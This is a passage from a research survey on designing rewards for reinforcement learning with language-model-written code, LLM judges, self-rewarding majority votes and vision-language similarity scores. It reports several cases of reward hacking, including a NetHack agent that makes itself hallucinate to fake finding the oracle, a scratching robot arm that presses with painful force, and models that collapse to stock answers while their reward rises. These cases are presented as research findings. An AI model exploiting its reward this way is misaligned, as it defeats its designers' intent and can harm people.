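Chang and colleagues report an average of 1.85 for REvolve, but their scores for the individual tasks average 1.97. The hand-written reward scored only 0.12 on the cabinet task, so R2E's perfect score of 1 counts as 8.13 on this scale. R2E was still ahead without the cabinet task, but by much less.

RF-Agent (2025) arranges earlier reward functions in a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide which one to revise next.

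### Comparing the searches at the same budget

*A Bird's-Eye View* ran six methods on 21 robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five of them, Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve, R* and RDA, trained 40 policies per search, while CARD trained four. REvolve did best in three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA did best on the humanoid tasks. The rest had no consistent order. CARD did worse, but by less than one would expect with a tenth of the training.

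The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped: keeping the training checkpoint that earned the most reward, summarising the feedback, ranking candidates by task success, and showing the language model the last four turns of its work. Separate populations and selection across all rounds, which resemble parts of REvolve and R2E, had no clear benefit on their own.

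Another experiment fills a gap in the evidence for Eureka by comparing five rounds of 16 candidates with a single round of 80, without feedback, on ten robot-arm tasks. The single round did at least as well, with a success rate 0.01 higher. Most of these tasks were easy, but on the three hardest it was still 0.04 ahead, within the margin of error. With only 16 candidates in total, using them all in one round gave the worst result on three of the ten tasks. Feedback seems to matter most when the task is hard and attempts are few. Claude Opus 5 is also far more capable than the GPT-4 that Ma and colleagues used, so its first drafts may need less revision.

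All of these experiments involve robots or simulated bodies, so they don't show whether the same searches would find good rewards for training language models.

### Feedback from people and video

A more efficient search still needs a way to tell which policy is better. *REvolve* (2024) is designed for tasks such as driving, where people can recognise good behaviour but struggle to write F. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues had people compare videos of trained policies, and used their choices to give each reward an Elo rating, as in chess. This rating replaces F, and the language model also receives people's written comments. *A Bird's-Eye View* used an automated version of REvolve that ranks rewards by a benchmark measure, so we can't use REvolve's good results there to assess the value of human judges.

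*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, instead of people. One of its tasks asks a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid learned to throw the package, which still counted as a success.

The RDA method first splits the instruction into stages. After training, GPT-5 observes the policy, gives each stage a score between 0 and 1, and explains the score, for example by noting that the robot reached the package but never got behind it. The search keeps the reward with the highest average score, and the model uses recurring failures to revise the code and, if necessary, the stages.

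On four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies followed the instructions better than Eureka's and succeeded about as often. GPT-4.1 graded how well they followed the instructions, so any weakness it shares with GPT-5 could have affected both the search and the grades. *A Bird's-Eye View* found that, for the highest-scoring policies, Claude Opus 5's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.23 for human raters. A search guided by such a judge may therefore be less able to improve a policy that is already good.

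DrEureka (2024), a follow-up to Eureka, trains policies for use on real robots. Its prompt asks for safe, stable and smooth movement, which Lee and colleagues say makes the rewards harder to exploit. After the search, the system varies physical properties such as friction to find the range of each in which the policy still succeeds. The language model uses these ranges to decide how much to randomise the simulator, and further policies are trained in the randomised simulator. The last step is to compare these policies on the real robot, where errors in the simulator can show up.

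### Three kinds of error

*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* separates evidence that reward code runs from evidence that it expresses the task and leads to the intended behaviour. The errors can be grouped similarly.

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The code doesn't run | It uses a variable that the simulator doesn't have | Run it for one step |
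| The code misreads a variable | It treats a joint force as a foot-contact reading | Test it on states where the correct reward is known |
| The code works as written but rewards the wrong behaviour | It pays a robot for approaching a goal, so the robot keeps leaving and returning | Watch a trained policy, or analyse the reward mathematically |

Code that doesn't run wastes little time, because one simulator step usually exposes the problem. A misread variable is harder to notice because the policy may improve anyway, as the running humanoid's did despite Eureka's faulty penalty. The last kind of error can occur even when every line does what its author intended.

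### A bonus for going back and forth

Suppose a robot is in a corridor, five steps from its goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. To help it learn, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that walks straight to the goal gets 4.90 in bonuses and 9.61 for arriving, a total of 14.51. A robot that steps forwards and backwards forever gets the bonus on every second step, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 50.25, so the robot does best by never reaching the goal.

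Potential-based shaping removes this profit. The designer gives each state a potential, Φ, and adds the following amount to the reward at each step:

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so that it is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward then earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and stepping back costs 0.95. When we add up the discounted amounts over T steps, the potentials in between cancel out:

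total shaping reward = γᵀ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The robot that walks to the goal ends with a potential of 0, so its total is 5. The robot that goes back and forth forever also gets a total of 5, because γᵀ shrinks towards 0.

| Added reward | Walk straight to the goal | Go back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1 for each step forward | 4.90 + 9.61 = 14.51 | 50.25 |
| Potential-based shaping | 5.00 + 9.61 = 14.61 | 5.00 |

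Shaping adds the same amount to both strategies, so only the reward for reaching the goal can make their totals differ. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that, under suitable conditions, this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged whatever potential the designer chooses.

The result also gives a fairer way to compare two reward functions, because it lets us ignore differences due to shaping. *A Bird's-Eye View* made this comparison using EPIC distance, where 0 means that two rewards have the same best policies. On the robot-arm tasks, the rewards found by four search methods were 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, while random rewards were about 0.65 away. Later rounds of search didn't find rewards closer to the benchmark's, and closeness hardly predicted how well the policy performed.

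### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee applies to the best possible policy, which limited training may never find. If a wall stands between the robot and its goal, a potential based on straight-line distance will draw the robot to the wall, and it may take a long time to learn to go round. Also, if a time limit stops the robot before it reaches the goal, the term γᵀ × Φ(last state) rewards some stopping points more than others, unless the designer sets the final potential to zero.

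In some tasks, the reward also has to depend on what has already happened. A robot bringing a cup to a table, for example, should be rewarded only once for picking up the cup. A reward machine handles this by tracking the current stage of the task. Picking up the cup earns a reward and moves the machine to the delivery stage, where dropping the cup and picking it up again earns nothing. People can inspect the stages and transitions, but the code still has to detect correctly when each stage is complete.

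Shaping also preserves any fault in the original reward. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, *A Bird's-Eye View* found nine policies that scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, but the human raters, two of the study's own authors, judged the movement of all nine unnatural. The team then wrote two simple control programs, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward, though few people would call either movement walking. In another task, a robot arm that scratched a patient's itch scored well while pressing with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark also has a reward based on human preferences, which gave this policy a poor score, but the search didn't use that reward.

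## Asking a language model to score or compare behaviour

A language model can judge qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as a fair or stubborn negotiating style. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 read what an agent did and used its judgement as the reward.

### A yes-or-no verdict as the reward

The prompt has four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective, an account of what the agent did, and a question asking whether this behaviour meets the objective. The user writes the objective once, before training, as a short description or a few examples. A hand-written program converts each episode into text for the prompt, and another converts GPT-3's reply into a reward of 1 for yes or 0 for no.

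Kwon and colleagues tried this on three tasks:

- In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection, both get nothing. The agent had to learn a user's rule, such as rejecting any offer below 30%. The prompt never stated the rule, but gave ten labelled examples or a single example with an explanation.
- In matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose an action, and the pair of choices determines what each receives. The prompt named a well-known objective, such as equal rewards, and gave no examples.
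- In DealOrNoDeal, the agent bargains with a partner over books, hats and balls. The prompt contained three example negotiations, each with a verdict on whether it showed the desired style and a short explanation.

The table gives averages over the objectives in each task. "Correct rewards" is the share of verdicts that matched the true reward, which the researchers knew because they had defined the objectives.

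| Task | Correct rewards, baseline | Correct rewards, GPT-3 | Agent accuracy, baseline | Agent accuracy, GPT-3 | Agent accuracy, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

In the Ultimatum Game and DealOrNoDeal, the baseline was a supervised model that learned a reward from the same labelled examples. The matrix games had no examples to learn from, so the baseline was GPT-3 without the objective in the prompt.

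A supervised model trained on three examples is a weak baseline. On the negotiation task, it would have needed hundreds more to match GPT-3. With ten examples of the Ultimatum Game, the two models did about equally well. GPT-3 did better when there was only one example, but this advantage depended on the explanation, which the supervised model couldn't use. The benefit of the method is that it saves users effort in labelling examples.

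The accuracy of the verdicts doesn't determine how well the agent learns. In the matrix games, GPT-3's answer counted as wrong if it included any incorrect outcome, but an agent needs to learn only one correct outcome, so fairly poor verdicts still trained good agents. When the goal was a "versatile" negotiating style, which meant never repeating a proposal, the supervised model answered no 96% of the time. About 70% of the negotiations did fail the test, so its accuracy looked respectable, but the agent almost never earned a reward, which left it little to learn from.

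In a pilot study, ten people each chose a negotiating style and labelled three examples of it. They rated how well the resulting agents matched that style on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.72, compared with 1.56 for agents trained on the same examples with the labels reversed. This was the only test in which the objective was a person's own idea of a style rather than the researchers' formula.

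### Scores and comparisons

A language model judge can score each answer or pick the better of two. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), used both methods.

For scores, the prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 10. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so a program can read off the probability of every rating and calculate the average:

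score = Σᵢ i × P(i), for i from 1 to 10

Suppose the judge gives an answer a 50% chance of a 7, a 30% chance of an 8 and a 20% chance of a 9. The score is 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 7.7. A second answer with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for the same ratings scores 7.5. Taking only the most likely rating would give both answers a 7, and if every answer in a GRPO group got the same rating, the group would contribute nothing to training.

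Comparisons avoid the need for a consistent scale, but they suffer from position bias, which is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The Google team's remedy was to ask about each pair twice, in both orders, and average the results. Here is an example with two summaries:

| Order in the prompt | Probability that A is better | Probability that B is better |
|---|---|---|
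| A first | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B first | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Using only one order would have given a misleading label, either a clear win for A or a modest win for B. Averaging the two scores cancels the advantage of coming first and leaves a slight preference for A. Averaging doubles the number of calls to the judge, and it can't recover a preference from a judge that always chooses the first summary, because every pair would score 0.50. The Google team found that position bias was especially common in smaller models.

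### Judging during training or in advance

Training can call the judge for every new answer or use a smaller reward model trained on the judge's labels. Kwon and colleagues saved GPT-3's verdicts and reused them for their two simpler games, but this works only when there are few possible outcomes.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared training a policy on direct scores with training it through a reward model. The task was summarisation, and the same small model, PaLM 2 XS, was the judge in both cases. Human raters preferred the policy trained on direct scores to a supervised baseline 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained with a reward model. In a side-by-side comparison of the two policies, raters preferred the one trained on direct scores 60% of the time.

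The Google team suggests that calling the judge directly worked better because a reward model loses some of the judge's information and goes out of date as the policy's answers change. However, the direct method used ratings from 1 to 10 while the reward model learned from comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from calling the judge directly.

### Constitutional AI

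The RLHF procedure behind InstructGPT relied on people for every comparison. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced some of those people with a language model. Their two-stage training method uses a "constitution" of 16 written principles about avoiding harm, which they say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way.

The first stage is supervised. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that people or another model wrote to provoke harmful replies. It then criticises its own answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites the answer. After four rounds, the researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful.

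In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives them as options A and B, along with a randomly chosen principle, and the probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label. These labels are used to train a reward model, and the rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF.

The reward model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by an AI model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people, so people still supplied much of the training signal.

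Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, with little loss of helpfulness. It also almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". However, the workers who labelled the earlier human data had rewarded evasive answers, while those who judged the finished assistants were told to prefer answers that explained the objection. The assistant trained on human labels had therefore learned a standard that the final judges did not use, which probably explains part of its lower harmlessness rating.

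Written principles are easier to change than a large set of labels. When long training made the assistant preachy, with stock reassurances in most of its replies to hostile prompts, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. This seemed to help, though they didn't measure the effect.

### How close AI labels come to human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared human and AI labels under equal conditions, which Constitutional AI had not done. It trained policies that differed only in whether people or an AI had labelled the comparisons. The policies were PaLM 2 XS models, the AI labeller was the much larger PaLM 2 L, and people judged the results.

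| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the supervised baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the supervised baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

The small differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. In direct comparisons, raters chose the policy trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Its lead on harmlessness was statistically significant. Training on both AI and human labels didn't improve on human labels alone.

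With its best prompt, PaLM 2 L agreed with the human preference on 78% of summary pairs. People agree with one another on 73% to 77% of pairs in the same dataset. The comparison may favour the model, because the 78% covers only pairs on which the human labeller was confident.

PaLM 2 XS was a much less accurate labeller, agreeing with people on only 62.7% of pairs. Yet raters preferred the policy trained on its labels to the baseline 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% for the policy trained on the large labeller's labels. This may be because random errors partly cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of pairs. In another of the study's experiments, however, more accurate labels produced a significantly better policy.

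Systematic errors from a test suite or a judge don't cancel out. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback as consistent but high in bias.

One response is to use both human and AI feedback. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* describes Hybrid RLAIF, a 2024 method developed after researchers found that AI feedback made answers less harmful but sometimes less correct. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers recent work on correcting a large set of AI labels with a small set of careful human ones.

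For reasoning tasks, developers have since turned to rewards based on answers that a program can check. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, attribute the strong results of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 series in mathematics, coding and science to these rewards. Language-model judges still have a role. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team used them to screen coding tasks before training. Judges can also apply a rubric where no program can check the whole answer.

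### Motif: preferences over game messages

Comparisons can also train agents that never write text. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used them for NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon. The game shows a short message on 10% to 20% of screens, such as "The door opens." Motif uses these messages as captions and works in three steps:

1. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, reads pairs of messages from recorded games and chooses the better one or neither.
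2. A small network learns a reward for each message from these choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula. A choice of neither counts as half a vote for each message.
3. An agent trains with PPO on this reward, either alone or added to the game's own reward.

Llama 2 runs only in the first step, so its size doesn't slow down training. Before the third step, Klissarov and colleagues set low rewards to zero. They also reduce the reward for a message each time it reappears in the same game, because otherwise the agent could keep collecting reward from one message.

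An agent trained only on Motif's reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself, and combining the two rewards worked better still. The agent trained on the score descended quickly into the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous, while Motif's agent fought more monsters and survived longer. Motif's reward works partly because Llama 2 favours messages about events that tend to lead to progress later, such as a door opening, so the agent gets useful feedback long before the score changes.

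Changing the prompt changed the agent's behaviour. After Klissarov and colleagues added a sentence favouring agents that maximise their gold, the agent collected 106% more gold. A sentence favouring combat led to 150% more kills.

The prompt could also have unintended effects. In the hardest task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With both rewards combined, it succeeded about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level. It had learned to make itself hallucinate by killing a yellow mold and eating the corpse. Hallucination makes monsters look like other characters, so if the agent then avoided fighting and survived, a nearby monster might eventually look like the oracle, and the environment would record a success.

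The agent was exploiting the environment's test for success, not an error in Llama 2's preferences. An agent trained only on the task reward never discovered the trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, where two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour can lead to unwanted behaviour when added together. The agent learned to survive and fight from Motif's reward, and those skills made the trick possible. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt without changing its meaning much, the agent learned to go down and look for the real oracle. That makes it hard to predict from the prompt alone what an agent will learn.

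ELLM, a related method by Du and colleagues (2023), has a language model suggest goals for the agent. As Klissarov and colleagues describe it, the reward is the cosine similarity between the goal and a caption of what the agent observes. A model converts both texts into vectors, and the similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. If the goal is "open the door", the caption "the door opens" should score highly. But "the door is locked" might also score quite well because its wording is similar, even though the agent hasn't achieved the goal.

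### Judges that reason before giving a verdict

All the judges so far can write out their reasoning before they answer. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* tested this by asking the model to explain which answer was better, then adding the explanation to the prompt and asking for a choice. With a basic prompt, agreement with human preferences rose from 76.1% to 77.5% for summaries, from 67.8% to 69.1% for helpfulness and from 69.4% to 70.6% for harmlessness. With a more detailed prompt, the gains were smaller or absent.

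Bai and colleagues saw a larger benefit from reasoning on 438 comparisons designed to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, especially with bigger models. Averaging the verdicts from five separate pieces of reasoning gave a further small gain, whereas similar averaging reduced agreement in the Google study. All these models dated from 2022 and 2023 and had no special training as judges, so the results are weak evidence of how much current reasoning models would gain.

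Reasoning also makes a judge overconfident. Once its reasoning has concluded that A is better, the model gives A a probability near 1, even when the decision was close. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.99 trains the reward model towards a gap of 4.6 points between the two answers, compared with only 0.4 for a label of 0.60. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the labels to between 0.40 and 0.60. Without this limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

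A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score or a choice. Developers can train it on pairs with known preferences, rewarding it when its verdict is right. Reading the assessment helps people spot a misunderstood instruction, but a correct verdict doesn't prove that the stated reasons are sound. In Constitutional AI, even inaccurate criticisms often led to better answers.

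### Models that reward their own answers

A policy can also serve as its own judge. This could work because recognising a good answer is sometimes easier than producing one, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. In one experiment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the judge was an exact copy of the policy before training. The policy's helpful replies still beat those of the supervised baseline 66% of the time.

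That judge stayed fixed while the policy changed. In a self-rewarding language model, the same model writes and scores the answers throughout training, so its standards can change along with its answers. Better judgement could then improve training, but a mistaken preference could also reinforce itself. Most early work on self-rewarding models dealt with open-ended instructions and trained on preference pairs.

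Mathematics questions have a single final answer, so a majority vote over the model's answers can replace scoring by the model. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 answers to each question and treated the most common one as correct. Each answer received a reward of 1 if it matched and 0 if it didn't, and GRPO used half of the answers to update the policy. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions without seeing the answer key.

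This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly. On MATH-500, the result was close to that from training on the true answers. Training on one benchmark also improved results on the others, so the model wasn't just memorising its own votes.

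Some of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer. Before training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 questions and 22% of the hardest, a surprisingly small difference. Training raised these figures to 71% and 39%, while the average length of its answers to the easiest questions fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. Answers could be at most 3,072 tokens long, so many of those before training may have been cut off. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which already had extensive training in reasoning and a much higher token limit, also improved, from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024.

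### How a wrong majority can give mostly right rewards

At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". For example, suppose a model gives eight wrong answers to a question. Two of them are 7 and the other six are all different. The majority answer is 7, so those two answers wrongly earn a reward of 1, but the other six correctly earn 0.

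The 92% overstates the quality of the signal. In this example, GRPO gives each answer of 7 an advantage of about 1.62 and every other answer about −0.54, so training makes only 7, a wrong answer, more likely. If a ninth answer had been correct, it would also have earned 0. The policy can learn correct answers directly only from questions where the majority is right, although what it learns there may carry over to other questions.

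More votes help only if the model's most likely answer is correct. Take a question with two possible answers:

| Chance that one answer is correct | Majority correct with 5 votes | Majority correct with 65 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 95% |
| 40% | 32% | 5% |

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training should account for how the vote's reliability varies between prompts. Sampling more answers can correct a vote that is wrong by chance, but the model needs outside information when its most likely answer is wrong.

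### When the gains stop

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that rewarding a model for matching the majority of its own answers drives the probability of its most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Once all the model's answers to a question are the same, the reward for that question can't rise any further.

The model can also agree with itself more easily by giving the same answer to every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes using three sets of questions. On two of them, the model did about as well as when trained on the true answers. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy on separate tests rose, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on the true answers continued to bring slow improvement.

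The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. By then, the model was writing nearly random text followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the question. The same collapse occurred on one of the other sets after longer training. Someone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well, so Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping early, using a small set of questions with known answers to find when accuracy peaks. This requires some human labels, though far fewer than ordinary training.

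*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 0 to a question about a sugar solution and to another about a spinning wheel. Its working contained the correct result both times. Each answer received a reward of 1 because all the model's other attempts at that question also ended in 0.

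He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with every reward they tested that was based on the model's own agreement or confidence. A confidence reward favours outputs whose tokens the model assigns high probabilities, and needs no vote. Their analysis suggests that all these rewards sharpen the preferences a model already has, which helps when its confident answers tend to be right. How soon training collapsed depended more on the model than on the engineering, so they propose using the number of steps before collapse as a quick test of how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with true answers.

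This seems to conflict with the success of TTRL, but dataset size may explain the difference. The later study reports that training on small, specialised datasets avoided collapse, even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. TTRL used benchmarks with at most a few hundred questions, while DAPO has thousands. Majority voting may therefore be safer for adapting a model to a small set of questions than for long, general training.

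Other methods try to make the vote harder to exploit. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also rewords each question and rewards answers that agree across the versions. Its votes remained accurate on three Qwen models, while the accuracy of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. A model that gave the same answer to everything would still pass this check. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, agreement alone can't guarantee that an answer is correct.

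*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools outside the model to check its answers, so that a common mistake doesn't gain votes from one round to the next. He et al. also tested self-verification on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Performance kept improving without the usual collapse, although they describe this evidence as preliminary.

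## Estimating reward from images and video

The judges described so far take text as input, and reward code such as Eureka's uses object positions from a simulator. A robot in a kitchen usually provides neither, but it has cameras, so a vision-language model can estimate the reward from their images or video.

### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

The simplest method resembles ELLM's comparison of a goal with a caption. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, has one encoder for text and another for images. Its training makes the vectors for a picture and its caption point in similar directions, so a program can compare the goal directly with the camera image. If g is the vector for the goal sentence and s the vector for the image, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

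reward = (g · s) / (|g| × |s|)

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used this reward to train a simulated humanoid. They call the method VLM-RM. The only reward for each task came from a one-sentence description, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A member of the team watched 100 attempts at each pose and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose at least half the time.

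The humanoid succeeded every time at five of the eight tasks: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, but never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that its round feet made standing on one leg almost impossible. Standing with hands on hips or arms crossed looks much like ordinary standing, and CLIP probably couldn't distinguish them.

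The pictures also had to look fairly realistic. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the humanoid knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%.

### Removing the background from the score

Much of an image has nothing to do with the goal, but all of it affects the cosine. VLM-RM has an optional correction that uses a second sentence, the baseline, to describe the scene without the goal. For kneeling, the baseline is "a humanoid robot". The line from the baseline's vector to the goal's vector represents the change the robot should make, and the correction moves the image's vector towards this line before comparing it with the goal:

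reward = 1 − ½ |α × (projection of s onto the line) + (1 − α) × s − g|²

All the vectors have length 1. The formula gives the ordinary cosine when α = 0, and when α = 1 only the image's position along the line affects the result.

Suppose each vector had just three numbers, one each for pose, robot and background. (Real vectors have hundreds or more, and the individual numbers don't have such clear meanings.) The baseline is (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and the goal is (0.6, 0.8, 0), so they differ only in pose.

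| Image | Vector | Cosine (α = 0) | Corrected reward (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost kneeling, distracting background | (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Halfway to kneeling, plain background | (0, 1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The two images get the same cosine similarity because the background lowers the score of the better pose. With the correction, the better pose scores higher. The line may miss something relevant, so Rocamonde and colleagues treat α as tunable. They found that most values between 0 and 1 worked better than either endpoint.

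On the kneeling task, the correction brought the reward closer to human labels, especially for small models. But the successes listed above all came without it, so the humanoid experiments don't show that it produces better policies.

### Do larger models give better rewards?

Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid to kneel using rewards from four CLIP models of different sizes. It succeeded every time with the largest model and never with the other three. The match between reward and human labels improved smoothly with model size, so it was of little use for predicting how large a model would need to be for training to succeed.

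Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, found a similar trend in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone. They turned the similarity into a yes-or-no reward by making the goal compete with other possible goals:

p(goal) = exp(similarity to goal / τ) / sum of exp(similarity / τ) over all the goals

The agent earns 1 if p exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect p. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to "open the calculator" and 0.25 to each of nine other goals. With τ = 0.01, this difference of 0.05 is enough to make p 0.94. The method needs a list of plausible alternative goals, for which Baumli and colleagues used ones they knew the agent could achieve.

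Increasing the model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the rewards more accurate on recorded behaviour in the house, and agents trained on those rewards earned more true reward. On the phone, a description of the finished screen worked better than an instruction to open the app, probably because captions usually describe what a picture shows. The agents earned less true reward than the model estimated, but the true reward didn't fall during training.

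Later work suggests that using a larger model won't solve the problem by itself. *From Goal-Conditioned to Language-Conditioned Agents via Vision-Language Models* (2024) examined scores from a model about ten times larger than those it lists from earlier studies. The score still had several peaks, was wrong for some positions, and changed sharply with small movements. A policy trained to increase such a score can easily get stuck at the wrong peak.

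Other methods adapt the model or the input. According to Baumli and colleagues, MineCLIP fine-tunes CLIP on Minecraft videos, and its score supplements a success reward where a program can check success, while RoboCLIP compares the goal with a video of the whole attempt and gives a single reward at the end. FuRL (2024) also builds on image-text similarity.

### A hand near a cup

Similarity measures how well an image matches a sentence, which may have little to do with how close the robot is to finishing. Suppose the goal is "a robot hand holding a cup". An image of a hand beside a cup already contains both objects and might score 0.30. When the fingers close, they hide part of the cup, and the score might fall to 0.29. A robot that receives this score at every step would earn more reward by hovering beside the cup than by picking it up. Potential-based shaping would stop it from collecting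 reward for hovering, but would still penalise the final grasp.

*FoMo rewards* (Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues, 2023) attributes this weakness to the way CLIP-style models learn. Such a model can detect a person and a hat but miss that the person is wearing the hat. It also largely ignores order, giving "do A then B" and "do B then A" almost the same vector. *Preference VLM* (2025) plots the cosine reward along an expert's demonstration and finds that it only partly tracks the expert's progress. Lee and colleagues, in their work on RDA, add that very different failures can receive the same similarity score, so the score doesn't show what the policy should correct.

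Some information isn't in the image. A camera above the table may not show whether the fingers touch the cup or are just above it. No ordinary picture shows how firmly they grip, and a single still can't show whether the cup is rising or falling. A better model can't recover these facts from the same picture, so the robot needs another camera, a video or a touch sensor.

Lubana and colleagues proposed a different score, the probability that a language model assigns to the instruction after processing the video. In simulated tabletop tasks, correct behaviour scored higher than several similar but incorrect versions. They didn't test the reward by training a policy with it.

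### Comparing pairs of images

A model that can't give a reliable score may still be able to tell which of two images is closer to the goal. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, built a reward from such comparisons. Training repeats these steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the system stores the images.
2. A vision-language model receives random pairs of images and the goal. It first describes and compares them, then chooses the better one or reports no difference.
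3. The system discards the pairs without a clear winner and fits a reward model to the rest with the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. The new reward model rescores all the stored experience, and the policy continues training.

The tests covered seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, opening a drawer and straightening a rope. Gemini-Pro made the comparisons for every task except cloth folding, where it did poorly and the team used GPT-4V instead. RL-VLM-F beat every other image-based method on all seven tasks. On six, it did at least as well as a version that took its comparisons from the benchmark's own reward. Rewards from CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, solved only the pole task, and RoboCLIP did poorly on the three tasks where the team tried it with a text goal.

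Asking the same vision-language model for a score between 0 and 1 also worked less well. On the drawer task, most scores were 0, so the reward model learned to always output 0. A comparison can still rank one unsuccessful attempt above another, which gives the policy something to learn from.

The comparisons were right more often than wrong on every task, and were more reliable when the images differed a lot. They could therefore become less reliable late in training, when most of the policy's attempts look alike. The fitted reward was also noisy, with many small dips along an expert's path, though it was usually highest near the goal.

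On three tasks, including the drawer, Wang and colleagues made the robot arm invisible in the images so that the model would focus on the object. The results therefore don't show that the model can judge a grip. Hiding the arm would also be harder on a real robot, because software would have to remove it from each image. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the same comparisons to recorded data, so the robot doesn't have to practise while the reward model is learning.

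### Estimating progress from shuffled frames

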